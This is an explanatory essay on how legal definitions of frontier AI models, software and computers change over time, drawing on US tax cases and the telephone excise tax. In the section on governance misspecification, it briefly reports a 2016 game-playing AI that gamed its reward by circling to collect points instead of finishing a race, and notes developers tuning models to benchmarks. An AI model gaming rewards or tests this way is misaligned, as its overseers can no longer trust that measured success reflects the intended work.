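# Defining frontier AI models in law: how legal definitions of computers, software and AI models change over time

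## How a law defines a technical object, and how a definition ages

In recent legislation, a frontier AI model is one of the most capable or most heavily trained AI models of its time. Since 2023 the European Union, the US federal government, California and New York have written rules for the companies that build such models, and each set of rules has to define which models it covers. Tax offices, customs authorities and export-control agencies have faced the same difficulty since the 1960s, because they had to describe computers and software in words or numbers while engineers kept changing what a computer was. Definitional drift is the change over time in what a legal term of this kind covers.

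A law needs a definition so that people can tell whether the law applies, preferably before they act. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that when they can't, some firms obey duties they do not have, others break the law unintentionally, and disputes over scope end up in court.

### Who can change it

A definition can sit in a statute, which a legislature enacts and amends, or in a regulation, which an agency issues under powers that a statute gives it. Agencies know more about their subject than legislators do and can move faster, but a US agency must normally publish its proposal, take public comments, answer them, and then wait at least 30 days before the new rule takes effect. The whole process takes from several months to several years. A statute takes far more political effort, but it has more democratic legitimacy,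 and opponents have fewer ways to challenge it in court.

Many laws use both levels. A US energy law provides for efficiency standards for "small electric motors" and defines the term only loosely. In 2010 the Department of Energy filled the gap with a regulation that drew the limits at 0.25 and 3 horsepower. The manufacturers' trade association sued, on the ground that a motor of more than 1 horsepower is not small, and lost in 2011, because the court found the statute ambiguous and the agency's reading reasonable. (Since a Supreme Court decision of 2024, American courts no longer owe agencies that kind of deference.)

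### Four ways to define

The most natural way to define an object is by what it does or what people use it for. In 2011, the first American law on driverless cars, passed in Nevada, defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself without a human's active intervention. A functional definition like this stays close to what lawmakers care about, but somebody must judge whether each case fits, and it may cover more than anyone planned. Commentators soon noticed that Nevada's definition included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, since the system briefly takes over from the driver. The legislature had to repeal the law and write a narrower definition.

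Lawmakers can instead pick a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the thing they care about, and set a threshold, the value above which the law applies. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour uses speed as a proxy for dangerous driving. Some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 40, but the limit works better than an instruction to "drive safely" because drivers and police can both measure speed.

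Another method refers to the state of the art, as in "the most advanced models". Such a relative definition changes with the technology, while an absolute numerical threshold stays the same until someone amends it. But a company cannot tell whether a relative definition covers its product without knowing what its competitors have built. Drafters can also tie the comparison to a date. One version of a 2024 California bill covered any future model likely to perform at least as well as a model trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

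Finally, a law can name items one by one. This makes it nearly certain what the law covers when the list is made, but someone then has to keep the list up to date. The US Toxic Substances Control Act uses a list in reverse. The Environmental Protection Agency records every chemical that companies make or have made in the country, and any substance missing from the record counts as new and needs permission. Designation applies the same method to single cases, as when the European Commission decides that a particular AI model belongs in the regulated class.

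### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Any proxy covers some objects that the law was not aimed at (over-inclusion) and misses some that it was aimed at (under-inclusion). An invented case illustrates both errors.

A city wants to license drones that could seriously injure someone if they fell. It cannot test every drone, so it requires a licence for any drone above 2 kilograms. Shops sell 100 models. Of the 20 dangerous ones, 18 weigh more than 2 kilograms, and so do 4 harmless ones. Five years later, manufacturers have learned to build large drones out of soft foam and small ones that fly extremely fast. Shops again sell 100 models, and 25 are now dangerous. The council, under pressure from the foam-drone makers, considers raising the threshold to 4 kilograms.

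| | Models needing a licence | Harmless but covered | Dangerous but missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first, 2 kg | 22 | 4 | 2 |
| Five years on, 2 kg | 40 | 25 | 10 |
| Five years on, 4 kg | 18 | 7 | 14 |

Nobody changed the text between the first row and the second. In the third row, raising the threshold excludes harmless drones from the definition, but also some dangerous ones. Lowering it would do the reverse. Moving the threshold can never reduce both mistakes at once. To do that, the city needs a different proxy or a second one alongside the first.

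### Three kinds of drift

The meaning of a legal term can change because a legislature or agency amends the text, because a court or agency reinterprets it, or because the technology changes while the text stays the same. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, has changed in all three ways, and *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) traces the sequence.

In 1986 the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act dealt with people who break into computers operated for the US government. In 1996 Congress amended it to protect any computer used in or affecting interstate commerce, which soon covered almost any computer with an internet connection. The key words hardly changed after that, but computers spread from government offices to ordinary workplaces and people's pockets. The act punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access", so once employers had policies on computer use,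 checking private email at work could plausibly count as a federal offence.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court reinterpreted a computer-crime law from the 1980s. A police officer had looked up a licence plate for private reasons in a database he was permitted to use for work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that a person exceeds authorized access only by reaching information that is off limits to them, whatever their motive. The majority worried about turning millions of ordinary computer users into criminals. The dissenters objected that the majority was reading the law in light of how people use computers now. Both positions were reasonable. When technology has changed since a law was written, a judge can read the words as their drafters meant them or in the way that makes sense today, and the two readings may differ.

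A law can also become outdated while its text stays the same, which is easier to miss than an amendment or a judgment because it leaves no record. New York law, for example, still requires a seat for the operator in public passenger elevators. Connolly (2018), in *Law Enforcement Access*, found that the procedure American police must follow to obtain someone's messages still depended mainly on the state of technology in 1986, when Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. Eight years later, Cooper (2026) still described gaps in the act in *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence*.

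### When the proxy parts from the purpose

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, names this failure after a problem in AI safety research. Engineers who train an AI system often cannot write down exactly what they want, so they reward something easier to measure. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points rather than finishing position. The program learned to circle endlessly and collect bonuses instead of finishing the race.

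The paper maps this onto law. A rule's purpose corresponds to what the engineers wanted, its text to the reward they wrote, and its effects in practice to what the program did. Governance misspecification occurs when a rule relies on a proxy and its effects fail to serve its purpose. The paper's starkest example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes and attached royalties to devices that copy "digital musical recordings", a term it defined so as to leave out computer hard drives. Less than six years later came the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied its music from a hard drive. When the record industry sued, the court conceded that its reading would gut the act but adopted it because the text allowed no other.

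To counter this, the paper recommends stating the purpose in the law itself, regularly reviewing whether the proxy still serves it, and giving agencies the means to update quickly. The paper acknowledges that the evidence for these remedies is thin, since there is little empirical work on purpose clauses and American agencies often treat mandatory reviews as box-ticking. All of its cases are failures, so they show well how a rule fails but not how often, because the sample leaves out rules that kept working, such as 55 mph limits that continued to serve their purpose. A more basic problem is that a rule may have several purposes, or its supporters may have disagreed about them, which leaves no single standard for judging the proxy.

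People can also deliberately exploit the gap between a proxy and what it stands for. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union got around the wording with missiles that came down before completing a full orbit. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) describes the same pressure in AI model testing, where developers organise their work around public benchmarks. The usual response is to build a better benchmark, but the paper argues that this treats each failure as a local fault when the whole system keeps producing them.

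### Should a law name the technology at all?

One response to ageing definitions is to stop defining technologies. Lawyers call a rule technology-neutral if it applies whatever tool someone uses, and technology-specific if it singles out a tool. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) treats these as two ends of a scale. Going from specific to neutral, a park could ban AK-47s, guns, weapons, or any activity that might hurt others. A technology-neutral rule can still be exact, such as a ban on noise above 50 decibels at night, and a technology-specific rule can be vague, such as a duty to be courteous with a leaf blower.

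Dickinson makes a broad case for neutrality, arguing that the general law of fraud, contract and injury already reaches new inventions without mentioning them. Legislators who write special rules have to guess where a technology is going. Wrong guesses stay in place because American rulemaking has accumulated so many procedures that agencies avoid reopening old rules, a problem lawyers call ossification. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, add that specific rules invite evasion. European law on genetically modified crops targets one technique, recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. They got commercially desirable traits this way, but the method may be no safer.

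The best argument for specific rules is that the lawmaker decides what is forbidden and people know it in advance, which matters most where the penalty is prison. A broad rule leaves the hard question for prosecutors, judges and the regulated companies themselves to settle later. Crootof and Ard also cite the legal scholar Paul Ohm's observation that specific rules stop applying as technology changes. A law about telephones, for example, does not govern the internet. Technology-neutral wording does not guarantee that a rule will last, either. Rules that require truck drivers to stop to sleep mention no technology, but they make sense only if the driver needs sleep.

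Much of the disagreement is about whether the law can wait until harm occurs. General law mostly acts after an injury, through damages or punishment, which is a reasonable way to deal with a defective product but a poor way to deal with a nuclear meltdown. For this reason, Wang and colleagues, who prefer neutral rules, accept technical criteria when a neutral rule would be impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and traceable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs. Dickinson offers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as a warning against special laws, but its history is a problem for both sides, because it was a special law whose loose general wording caused the harm.

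### Training compute, foundation models and the word "frontier"

Modern AI models are a hard case for neutral drafting because of how companies build them. A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, a computer has the model guess missing words in enormous amounts of text and adjusts the parameters after each guess to make the next one slightly better. Engineers call this self-supervision because the text itself supplies the right answers. Shorter stages follow. In fine-tuning, the model learns from a smaller set of examples chosen for a task or a manner of answering. In reinforcement learning, it receives rewards for good answers, sometimes based on human ratings. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Running the finished model to answer questions is called inference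 and is not part of training.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to make a model, and it is so large that people write it as a power of ten. Several American drafters set their threshold at 10^26 operations. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that figure, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months. Pretraining has usually accounted for most of the training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1 per cent of the total.

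Pretraining on broad data produces a model that isn't limited to one task. The same model can draft a contract or write a children's story. Researchers at Stanford coined the term "foundation model" for this in 2021, according to Aspen Digital, whose handbook collects legal definitions of AI, and the term has since appeared in federal bills and state law. Wang and colleagues argue that because the uses have nothing in common, legislators who want to regulate the model itself can rely on little except technical properties such as its size or its compute. They consider those properties poor proxies for harm and would rather regulate the uses.

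Lawmakers who chose to regulate the model did so largely because developers had found that more compute tends to make models more capable, but could not predict which abilities would appear. Some of the possible ones, such as help with biological weapons, were alarming. These models were called "frontier" because they go beyond what anyone has examined. Compute was a suitable basis for a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas capability can be measured only once the model exists. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes compute thresholds as a simple and admittedly imprecise way to pre-select models for closer attention. In 2024 the most capable models had taken at most about 5×10^25 operations to train, so a threshold of 10^26 was just above the level developers had experience with.

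Compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and either proxy can fail. *Legal Considerations* discusses a more direct alternative, similar to the chemicals list, in which a model would count as frontier until regulators understood it. But somebody would have to decide, for each model, when regulators understood it.

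## Software in tax law since 1969

American tax law shows how legal definitions of technology hold up over time, because officials have had to classify software since the 1960s and companies that dislike the result can take it to court. A business pays tax on its profit, so it wants to subtract, or deduct, its costs as early as it can. When a cost buys something that lasts, the business must usually spread the deduction over several years, which accountants call depreciation for physical things and amortisation for things such as patents. A tax credit is worth more than a deduction of the same size, because it is subtracted from the tax bill itself. Congress writes the tax statutes, and the Treasury Department and its tax-collecting bureau, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), fill in the details with regulations and less formal guidance.

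### What counts as software

In *Rev. Proc. 69-21* (1969), the IRS told examiners and taxpayers which treatments of software costs it would accept. The procedure's definition of software covered "all programs or routines used to cause a computer to perform a desired task", along with their documentation. It included operating systems, application programs and compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run. It excluded procedures outside the computer, such as instructions to transcription operators.

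The IRS reasoned that writing software closely resembles research and deserves similar tax treatment. A company could deduct the whole cost of writing a program at once or spread it over five years. Purchased software counted as part of the computer if the seller included it in the computer's price. If the seller charged for it separately, it was an intangible asset, and the buyer spread the cost over five years or less.

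Congress first wrote a definition of software into this area of tax law in August 1993, in a law on company acquisitions. Under that law, a company that buys another must spread the cost of assets such as customer lists and goodwill over 15 years. Congress exempted both programs that the general public can readily buy, under a nonexclusive licence and without substantial modification, and any other software that a company acquires without buying a business. The U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 197* (2023) still carries the 1993 wording, which defines software as "any program designed to cause a computer to perform a desired function". Databases count only if they are in the public domain and incidental to a program.

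The 1993 law made the 1969 guidance partly wrong, and the IRS replaced it in 2000 with *Rev. Proc. 2000-50*. The new definition refers to programs "designed" to make a computer do something, where the 1969 text had "used". It also describes a program as a sequence of machine-readable code, includes any medium that might hold one, and excludes databases on the same terms as Congress had. Its list of examples is almost word for word the 1969 list, so it still includes "executive systems" and "monitors". Buyers now spread the cost of software over 36 months.

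The consequences changed far more than the definition did. Suppose a company pays $300,000 for a program with its own price tag:

| Rule | Period | Deduction in a full year |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 guidance | 5 years | $60,000 |
| Since 1993, bought on its own | 36 months | $100,000 |
| Since 1993, specialised program acquired with a business | 15 years | $20,000 |

In *Extensions of Remarks* (Baker, 1996), a California congressman introducing a bill called the 15-year rule "punitive" and proposed a two-year period for all software, regardless of how a company acquired it. The 15-year rule is still in the tax code.

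The definition has lasted because it describes what a program does and mentions no size, speed or storage medium, though it depends on the word "computer", which the tax code defines separately. The lawsuits described below were about which older legal category software belonged to, not whether something was software.

### Is a program a tangible thing?

In 1966 a company called Universal paid IBM $289,836 for a computer and two sets of punched cards. One set held IBM's standard program for the machine. The other held a tax program that the two companies' staff had written together, at an estimated cost of $106,000. The District of Columbia taxed "tangible personal property", meaning physical possessions other than land and buildings, under a 1922 statute, and it wanted to tax the whole package. The local tax court assigned half the price, about $145,000, to the hardware and left the other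 half untaxed.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that split in *District of Columbia v. Universal Computer Associates Inc* (1972). The judges thought the punch cards themselves were worth almost nothing, since Universal had paid for the knowledge punched into them and could destroy them once the computer had read them. To interpret the property tax, which dated from 1922, the judges also relied on IBM's practice of billing separately for software since 1969 and on that year's IRS guidance on deductions, which treated separately priced software as intangible.

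For federal income tax, by contrast, companies wanted software to count as tangible property. In 1962 Congress created the investment tax credit, which let a business subtract from its tax a percentage of what it spent on "tangible personal property". The statute did not define the phrase, and a Treasury regulation excluded only intangibles "such as patents, copyrights, and subscription lists".

A Fifth Circuit decision about seismic data, *Texas Instruments Incorporated v. United States* (1977), shaped the later software cases. A Texas Instruments subsidiary sent sound into the ground offshore, recorded the echoes on magnetic tape, and sold pictures of the rock layers to companies looking for oil. This work cost $934,070 in 1968 and $2,243,973 in 1969. The IRS allowed the investment tax credit only on the raw tape and film. The court allowed it on the full cost because the data existed only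 in the recordings and would be lost if the tapes and film were destroyed before anyone copied them. The judges also cited a Senate committee's 1971 statement that film negatives were tangible, which endorsed Walt Disney's court victory over the IRS.

Eleven years later, in *Ronnen*, the US Tax Court applied the same reasoning to a program for nursing homes and reached the opposite result. It held that the software's value lay in its intangible elements, not in the tape. The court followed *Ronnen* in several later cases.

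Comshare, a Michigan company, bought source code, the human-readable form of a program, and made software products from it. It paid about $3.5 million in fiscal 1982 and about $750,000 the next year. The code came on tape, and a blank tape would have cost one or two hundred dollars. The IRS classed the purchases as intangible property, which raised Comshare's tax by about $40,000 and would have denied it about $425,000 in credits.

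In *Comshare, Inc. v. United States* (1994), the Sixth Circuit agreed with the government that the code was intangible but held that Comshare had bought tangible property, because it would have paid nothing for code that the seller could not deliver on tape or disc. The government argued that seismic echoes are physical events while programs record only thought. The court replied that "sound waves and brain waves are about equally incorporeal". It added that Roman coin dies also held information, and nobody doubts that they were tools. A government expert said that the seller could have sent the code by telephone. Comshare answered that the affordable lines of the time could not carry a large program reliably, but the court thought that whether the code could have been sent by telephone made no difference.

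The U.S. Tax Court reversed its position three years later in *Norwest Corp. v. Commissioner* (1997), a dispute partly over tax credits for software. Norwest, a Minneapolis bank, had bought ordinary operating and application programs on tapes and disks between 1983 and 1986. Judge Halpern and eight colleagues admitted that the court had decided *Ronnen* without rigorous analysis. They could find no principled difference between seismic data and a program, since either can be produced again.

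The majority did not adopt the *Comshare* test either. That test treated software as tangible because the buyer needed a tape, so software might stop being tangible once telephone lines improved, and the judges did not think its tax category should depend on how it could be delivered. They looked at what the buyer had acquired. Someone who buys the right to copy and sell a program has bought part of a copyright, which is intangible. Norwest had bought copies for its own use, and the majority counted a copy as tangible whatever its contents were worth. They cited the 1962 Senate report's statement that Congress did not intend a narrow definition of tangible personal property.

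Jacobs dissented in *Norwest Corp. v. Commissioner*, joined by four colleagues. He wrote that nobody pays thousands of dollars for a disk and that programmers could retype a lost program from its written documentation. He also argued that the majority had quoted the Senate report out of context, because the report's sentence about narrowness introduces examples like grocery store counters and gasoline pumps, which state law might treat as part of a building. The sentence therefore concerns the word "personal" and has little to do with "tangible". Other taxpayers had relied on the settled rule and never claimed the credit.

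Jacobs was probably right about the report, and the majority conceded in a footnote that its examples were about fixtures. But the majority's test was more durable, because it gives the same answer for a floppy disk and a download. Jacobs agreed that tangibility should not depend on the state of communications technology.

Judges alone changed the treatment of software from intangible to tangible. Congress did not change the words "tangible personal property" during this period, and it had abolished the credit by the time the Sixth Circuit and the Tax Court ruled. The later rulings did not simply reverse the earlier ones. The 1972 case concerned a different tax, and the Tax Court thought that *Ronnen* might still be right on its facts, since the buyer there had acquired rights to sell the program. Still, a disk that a bank bought in 1985 was tangible for the credit and, if priced separately,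 an intangible asset under the 1969 guidance. Universal won in 1972 by arguing that its software was intangible, while Texas Instruments, Comshare and Norwest later won by arguing that their tapes were tangible. A Vermont bank also argued that its software was tangible, but lost in a federal district court in 1988.

### Software that a company writes for itself

Congress created a separate credit for research in 1981. According to ThinkAdvisor's *How is computer software treated for purposes of the research and development tax credit* (2024), people generally assumed at first that any research that qualified for deductions would also qualify for the credit. In 1986 Congress excluded programs developed "primarily for internal use" from the credit, except where Treasury regulations provided otherwise. Companies could claim the credit for programs they developed to sell, lease or license, as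 they would for any other product.

The statute did not explain "internal use", but the committee report outlined the exception. According to Tax Notes' *IRS Seeks Comments on Application of Research Credit Rules to Internal-Use Software*, the software had to meet three conditions in addition to the ordinary ones for research: it had to be innovative, its development had to involve significant economic risk, and the company must have been unable to buy it commercially. Tax Notes' *Research Credit for Internal-Use Software Requires Higher Standard* (1998) reports the Tax Court's ruling on this point, written by Judge Jacobs, in another case involving Norwest.

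The Treasury needed 30 years to settle the rest. It issued final regulations in January 2001 and reopened them within weeks. It proposed a different version that December, then asked for comments again in 2004. Tax Notes' *Proposed Regs Address Research Credit for Internal Use Software* reprints its next proposal, from 2015. Congress renewed the credit repeatedly during these years without changing the definition. The IRS's *Chief Counsel Advice 201650012* (2016), a memo from the agency's lawyers, describes which rules companies could use in the meantime. For more than a decade, they could apply the internal-use rules from either the abandoned final version of 2001 or the proposal that followed, as long as they applied all of one set.

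The technology had also changed. In 1986 it made sense to separate software that a company sold from software it kept for itself, which usually only employees used. Then banks, airlines and shops began letting customers use their systems. A bank does not sell its payment website, but the website is hardly internal, because customers use it and the bank may compete for them on how well it works.

The final rule of 2016 therefore classifies software by its purpose and by who interacts with it. Software is for internal use if the company develops it for general and administrative functions, which the rule limits to financial management, human resources and support services. It is not for internal use if the company intends to sell, lease or license it, or to let outsiders such as customers and suppliers use it to start operations or look up data on the company's system. Many programs serve both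 staff and outsiders. According to the State of Indiana's *Internal Use Software*, a company can claim part of the shared cost of such a program only if outsiders account for at least 10 per cent of its use.

The test uses contact with outsiders as a proxy for innovation. Congress seems to have wanted to stop paying for routine back-office automation, such as payroll systems, which have no outside users. But a routine customer portal passes the test, while an innovative scheduling system for warehouse staff has to meet the stricter three-part test. A company can also add an unnecessary customer login to a system so that it passes. The main advantage of the proxy is that a company can predict who will use a program more easily than anyone can judge how innovative it is.

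### Software development as research spending

The 1969 guidance let companies treat software development like research because that treatment was generous. In 2017 Congress required companies to treat it that way, passing a tax law that counted all spending on software development as research spending. From 2022, the law also required companies to spread research spending over five years for work done in the United States and 15 years for work done abroad, instead of deducting it at once.

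A start-up with $1 million in revenue that paid its American programmers $1 million would have had no profit under the old rules and owed no tax. Under the new rules, it had to spread the deduction for those wages over five years, starting at the midpoint of the first year, so it could deduct only a tenth of them that year. It therefore had a taxable profit of $900,000 and, at the 21 per cent corporate rate, owed $189,000 in tax, even though it had spent all its revenue on wages.

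The law did not define software, although the definition now mattered much more. In July 2023 The Tax Adviser, a journal for accountants, was still using the 2000 definition. That September the IRS issued Notice 2023-63, interim guidance that kept the idea of software as code that makes a computer perform a function and focused on which activities count. Planning, designing, writing and testing a program count, but training staff, converting data and routine maintenance after launch do not. Tax Notes now marks its copy of the IRS's 2000 guidance as partly obsolete because of the 2023 notice.

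In July 2025 Congress reversed most of the change by adding section 174A to the tax code. It restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States, starting with tax years that began after 2024. Foreign research must still be deducted over 15 years. Software development still counts as research for the deduction, but the research credit still generally excludes software developed for internal use. A payroll program that a company writes for its own staff therefore qualifies as research for the deduction but usually not for the credit.

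Congress made the largest changes to the after-tax cost of software, in 1986, 1993, 2017 and 2025, but only the 1993 law defined software. The IRS and the Treasury wrote the other definitions, usually years later.

### From programs to digital content and cloud services

How tax law classifies a cross-border software transaction determines which country may tax the income. If an American company pays a foreign one $1 million for the right to copy and sell a program in the United States, the payment is a royalty, and without a tax treaty the American company must generally withhold 30 per cent in tax, or $300,000. If it pays for services that the foreign company performs abroad, it generally withholds nothing.

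The Treasury issued rules for classifying software transactions in 1998. The IRS's *Classification of Certain Transactions Involving Computer Programs* sorts them into transfers of copyright rights, transfers of copyrighted articles, services, and know-how. The Tax Court had already drawn on a draft of these rules in *Norwest* to distinguish a copyright from a copy. The text published by the IRS (2013) lists four copyright rights: to make copies for distribution to the public, to prepare new programs based on the old one, to perform the program publicly, and to display it publicly. Anyone who gets a copy without those rights has a copyrighted article. The copy may be on a floppy disk, a hard drive "or in any other medium", wording that kept the rule usable after floppy disks fell out of use.

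The rules did not help with two later developments. They covered only computer programs, so downloaded films and songs had no specific rule, though they raised the same question. Customers also increasingly used programs that ran on the seller's machines, without receiving a copy. The Treasury Department had faced this problem in 2005 with a deduction for domestic producers, which required a company to sell, lease or license its software. The department proposed to treat online access as a service, which would have denied the deduction to companies that offered their programs only through online access. The leaders of Congress's two tax committees wrote to ask it to reconsider.

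In January 2025 the Treasury amended the 1998 rules on both points. It replaced "computer program" with "digital content", which covers programs, books, films, music and other material in digital form. The material must be under copyright, or out of copyright only because the term expired or the creator put it in the public domain. The Treasury also added a category of cloud transactions, in which a customer gets on-demand access over a network to hardware, digital content or similar resources. It classed all of these transactions as services. Under these rules, a company that stops offering a program as a download and instead runs it for customers over the internet now earns service income, even if the code is unchanged.

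## Computers and telephone calls in tax and customs law since 1965

The tax code's definition of software relies on the word "computer", which Congress defined in the mid-1980s in section 168 of the Internal Revenue Code. That section governs how businesses spread the cost of equipment over several years.

### What counts as a computer

For this purpose, a computer is a "programmable electronically activated device" that can accept information, apply prescribed processes to it and supply the results, with or without human intervention. It must also have a central processing unit with "extensive storage, logic, arithmetic, and control capabilities". Auxiliary machines designed to work under a computer's control count as peripheral equipment and get the same treatment.

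Many office machines already contained chips, so Congress added exclusions. Typewriters, calculators, adding and accounting machines, copiers and "similar equipment" are not computers. Congress also excluded anything built into a larger object that isn't a computer, such as the chip that controls a car's engine, and equipment of a kind that people use mainly for amusement. The exclusions by name have come to matter more over time. A modern office copier has a processor, a hard disk and a network connection, so it would easily pass the general test, but it is still not legally a computer because Congress excluded copiers by name.

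A smartphone also passes the general test, since it runs programs and its storage would have been extensive by any standard of the 1980s. Congress did not name telephones among the exclusions. Someone could argue that phones fall under the exclusion for equipment used mainly for amusement. Because that exclusion refers to the kind of equipment, the answer would depend on what phone owners generally do, not on what one business does with its phones. The better reading is probably that a smartphone is a computer. The drafters attached no number to "extensive", so the definition has not needed a new figure every few years, but the exact amount of storage it requires is unclear.

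Officials have had more trouble with the research tax credit, because its rule on computers assumes a particular way of using them. The credit originally covered payments for the use of any personal property in research. In 1986 Congress narrowed this to payments for the right to use computers, which were then too expensive for small companies to buy. Under a 1989 Treasury regulation, someone else must own and operate the computer, it must be off the company's premises, and the company must not be its primary user. The regulation mentions time-sharing, in which people at separate terminals shared one distant mainframe.

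The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot* (2026) points out that neither Congress nor the Treasury has revised these rules. Cloud computing resembles time-sharing, but a company that rents capacity on demand may not know which servers did its work, let alone whether it was the primary user of any of them. It is also unclear whether "the computer" is the employee's laptop, the remote server or the software running on it. The article's contributors work with the accounting firm KPMG, whose clients would gain from a looser rule, but the difficulty is real. The section 168 definition doesn't resolve it, because that definition covers both the laptop and the server, while the regulation assumes there is only one computer.

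### Listed property

In 1984 Congress used the same definition of a computer for a different purpose. It was concerned that business owners could buy things as business expenses and then use them at home, so it made a list of such "listed property". The original list covered cars, other means of transport, property for entertainment or recreation, and computers. Owners had to keep records proving their business use. If business was not the main use, they also had to deduct the cost more slowly.

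Suppose a consultant bought a $2,000 laptop and used it 45 per cent of the time for work. On the usual five-year schedule, she could deduct 20 per cent of the business share in the first year, or $180. Because the laptop was listed property, she had to use the slower schedule and could deduct only 10 per cent, or $90. If her tax rate was 25 per cent, the rule cost her $22.50 that year, most of which she got back later. She also had to log her use of the laptop.

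A computer was left off the list if its owner used it only at a regular business establishment. A home office counted as one only if it met the strict test for deducting the cost of a home office. In 1984 this exception covered most business computers, because they were too heavy to carry home. As laptops spread, fewer and fewer machines qualified, though the text of the exception stayed nearly the same.

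According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Limitation on depreciation for luxury automobiles*, Congress added "any cellular telephone (or other similar telecommunications equipment)" to the section's list of property in 1989, for phones that owners began using from 1990. It removed phones in 2010, for tax years beginning after 2009, and computers in December 2017, for machines that owners began using from 2018. The notes do not give reasons, but the other items on the list suggest them. In 1989 a mobile phone was an expensive device that went wherever its owner went, much like a company car. By 2010 it was an ordinary tool, and logging every call took more effort than the tax at stake justified. The same had become true of laptops well before 2017. Congress kept cars on the list in 2017 but raised the first-year limit on deductions for them from $2,560 to $10,000.

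The 2010 amendment removed phones from the list but left computers on it, and a smartphone fits the definition of a computer. Read literally, the law still listed a smartphone that a plumber bought in 2012, as a computer. A court would probably have rejected that reading, since it would have made the amendment almost pointless. But the example shows how a law that names two devices separately can produce an unintended result when manufacturers combine them.

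### The toll call of 1965

Congress first taxed telephone calls in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War, and after several repeals the tax has been in force continuously since 1932. In 1958 Congress defined a taxable long-distance call broadly, as a telephone conversation with a toll charge paid in the United States. In 1965 it adopted a more exact definition, which required a toll charge that "varies in amount with the distance and elapsed transmission time of ...".

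This was a fair description of how long-distance pricing worked. AT&T was the only long-distance company, and it priced each minute by distance, in mileage bands. It also sold businesses a flat-rate service for unlimited calls to a region, and Congress defined that service separately. The same law cut the tax from 10 per cent to 3 and scheduled its abolition for 1 January 1969, so the drafters had little reason to think about how companies might charge in later decades. The Vietnam War then created new spending pressure. Congress repeatedly extended the tax and made it permanent in 1990, leaving the 1965 definition unchanged.

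By then AT&T had competitors. Its share of long-distance revenue fell from 95 per cent in 1982 to about 60 per cent in 1993, and companies began offering one price per minute for calls to anywhere in the country. AT&T stopped charging by distance in 1997. The companies kept collecting the tax from their customers and passing it to the IRS.

OfficeMax, a chain of office-supply shops, bought long-distance service from MCI between 1999 and 2002 at flat rates per minute. It sought a refund of $380,296.72 in tax because its charges varied with time but not with distance. The Sixth Circuit ruled for the company in *OfficeMax, Inc. v. United States* (Sutton 2005). According to the government, as much as $9 billion in refund claims depended on this case and others like it.

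The government argued, with some evidence, that "and" can mean "or". The same part of the tax code lists the taxable services as local service, toll service "and" teletypewriter service, though no service could be all three at once. Sutton replied that "and" has to join alternatives in such lists because the items are mutually exclusive, whereas a price can easily vary with both distance and time, as it did in 1965. Reading "and" as "or" would also have meant that Congress was providing for a charge that varied only with distance, so that a call from Ohio to Montana cost the same however long it lasted. The government couldn't show that anyone had ever sold calls that way. Congress had also used broader wording in the same law, which taxed teletypewriter service whether the charge was a flat amount, depended on distance and time, or was set "in some other manner".

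The government's other main argument was that Congress in 1965 had wanted to tax all long-distance calls, and had described the price list only because that was how AT&T charged. The IRS had taken this view in 1979, when it ruled that a ship-to-shore satellite service was taxable even though its charges did not vary with distance. But the IRS admitted in the ruling that the service did not "literally" meet the definition. Sutton answered with the example of an imaginary tax from 1890. A tax on "any vehicle of transportation" would have covered airplanes once they existed, but a tax on vehicles for carrying passengers "by land or sea" would not have, even if the legislators had aimed to tax all transport.

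Judge Rogers argued in dissent that a charge that varies with "distance and elapsed transmission time" may be one that varies with either, without "and" having to mean "or". He compared a dinner guest who says "I like bourbon and water" with one who says "I like beer and wine". Nobody would serve the second guest beer mixed with wine. Rogers found it hard to believe that Congress had meant to let a phone company abolish the tax by merging its six or seven mileage bands into one. Congress had also collected and spent the money for years, and all its members had received phone bills with the tax on them.

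Sutton's reading is better. Calls had never been priced by distance alone, so the "and" in "distance and time" is closer to the one in "bourbon and water", where the two go together. Rogers was right that the result was strange, and Sutton more or less agreed. He observed that a legislature that ties a tax to the way a private company charges has handed that company part of its taxing power.

A trial judge in Washington had already considered who should fix such a problem. In *National Railroad Passenger Corp. v. United States*, Collyer (2004) ruled for the passenger railway Amtrak and wrote that the 1965 definition might, in hindsight, "be considered ephemeral", but that only Congress could update it. She noted that Congress had done so in 1965, when it wrote the flat-rate service, then the newest on the market, into the law.

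### Giving the money back

Between May 2005 and May 2006, five federal appeals courts ruled for taxpayers. The IRS had proposed a regulation in 2003 that would have written its own reading into the rules, and after the first defeat it announced that it would keep collecting the tax. On 25 May 2006, the IRS accepted the rulings in *Notice 2006-50* (2006), which told phone companies to stop collecting the tax on long-distance service after July and offered refunds for service billed after February 2003. The refunds did not cover tax that customers had paid on time-only calls between 1997 and early 2003.

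The tax on local calls survived, and whether a customer owes it still depends on the layout of the bill. A company that states the local charge separately has to collect tax on it. A plan that combines local and long-distance calls without a separate local charge is not taxable, so most mobile plans and internet telephony are exempt.

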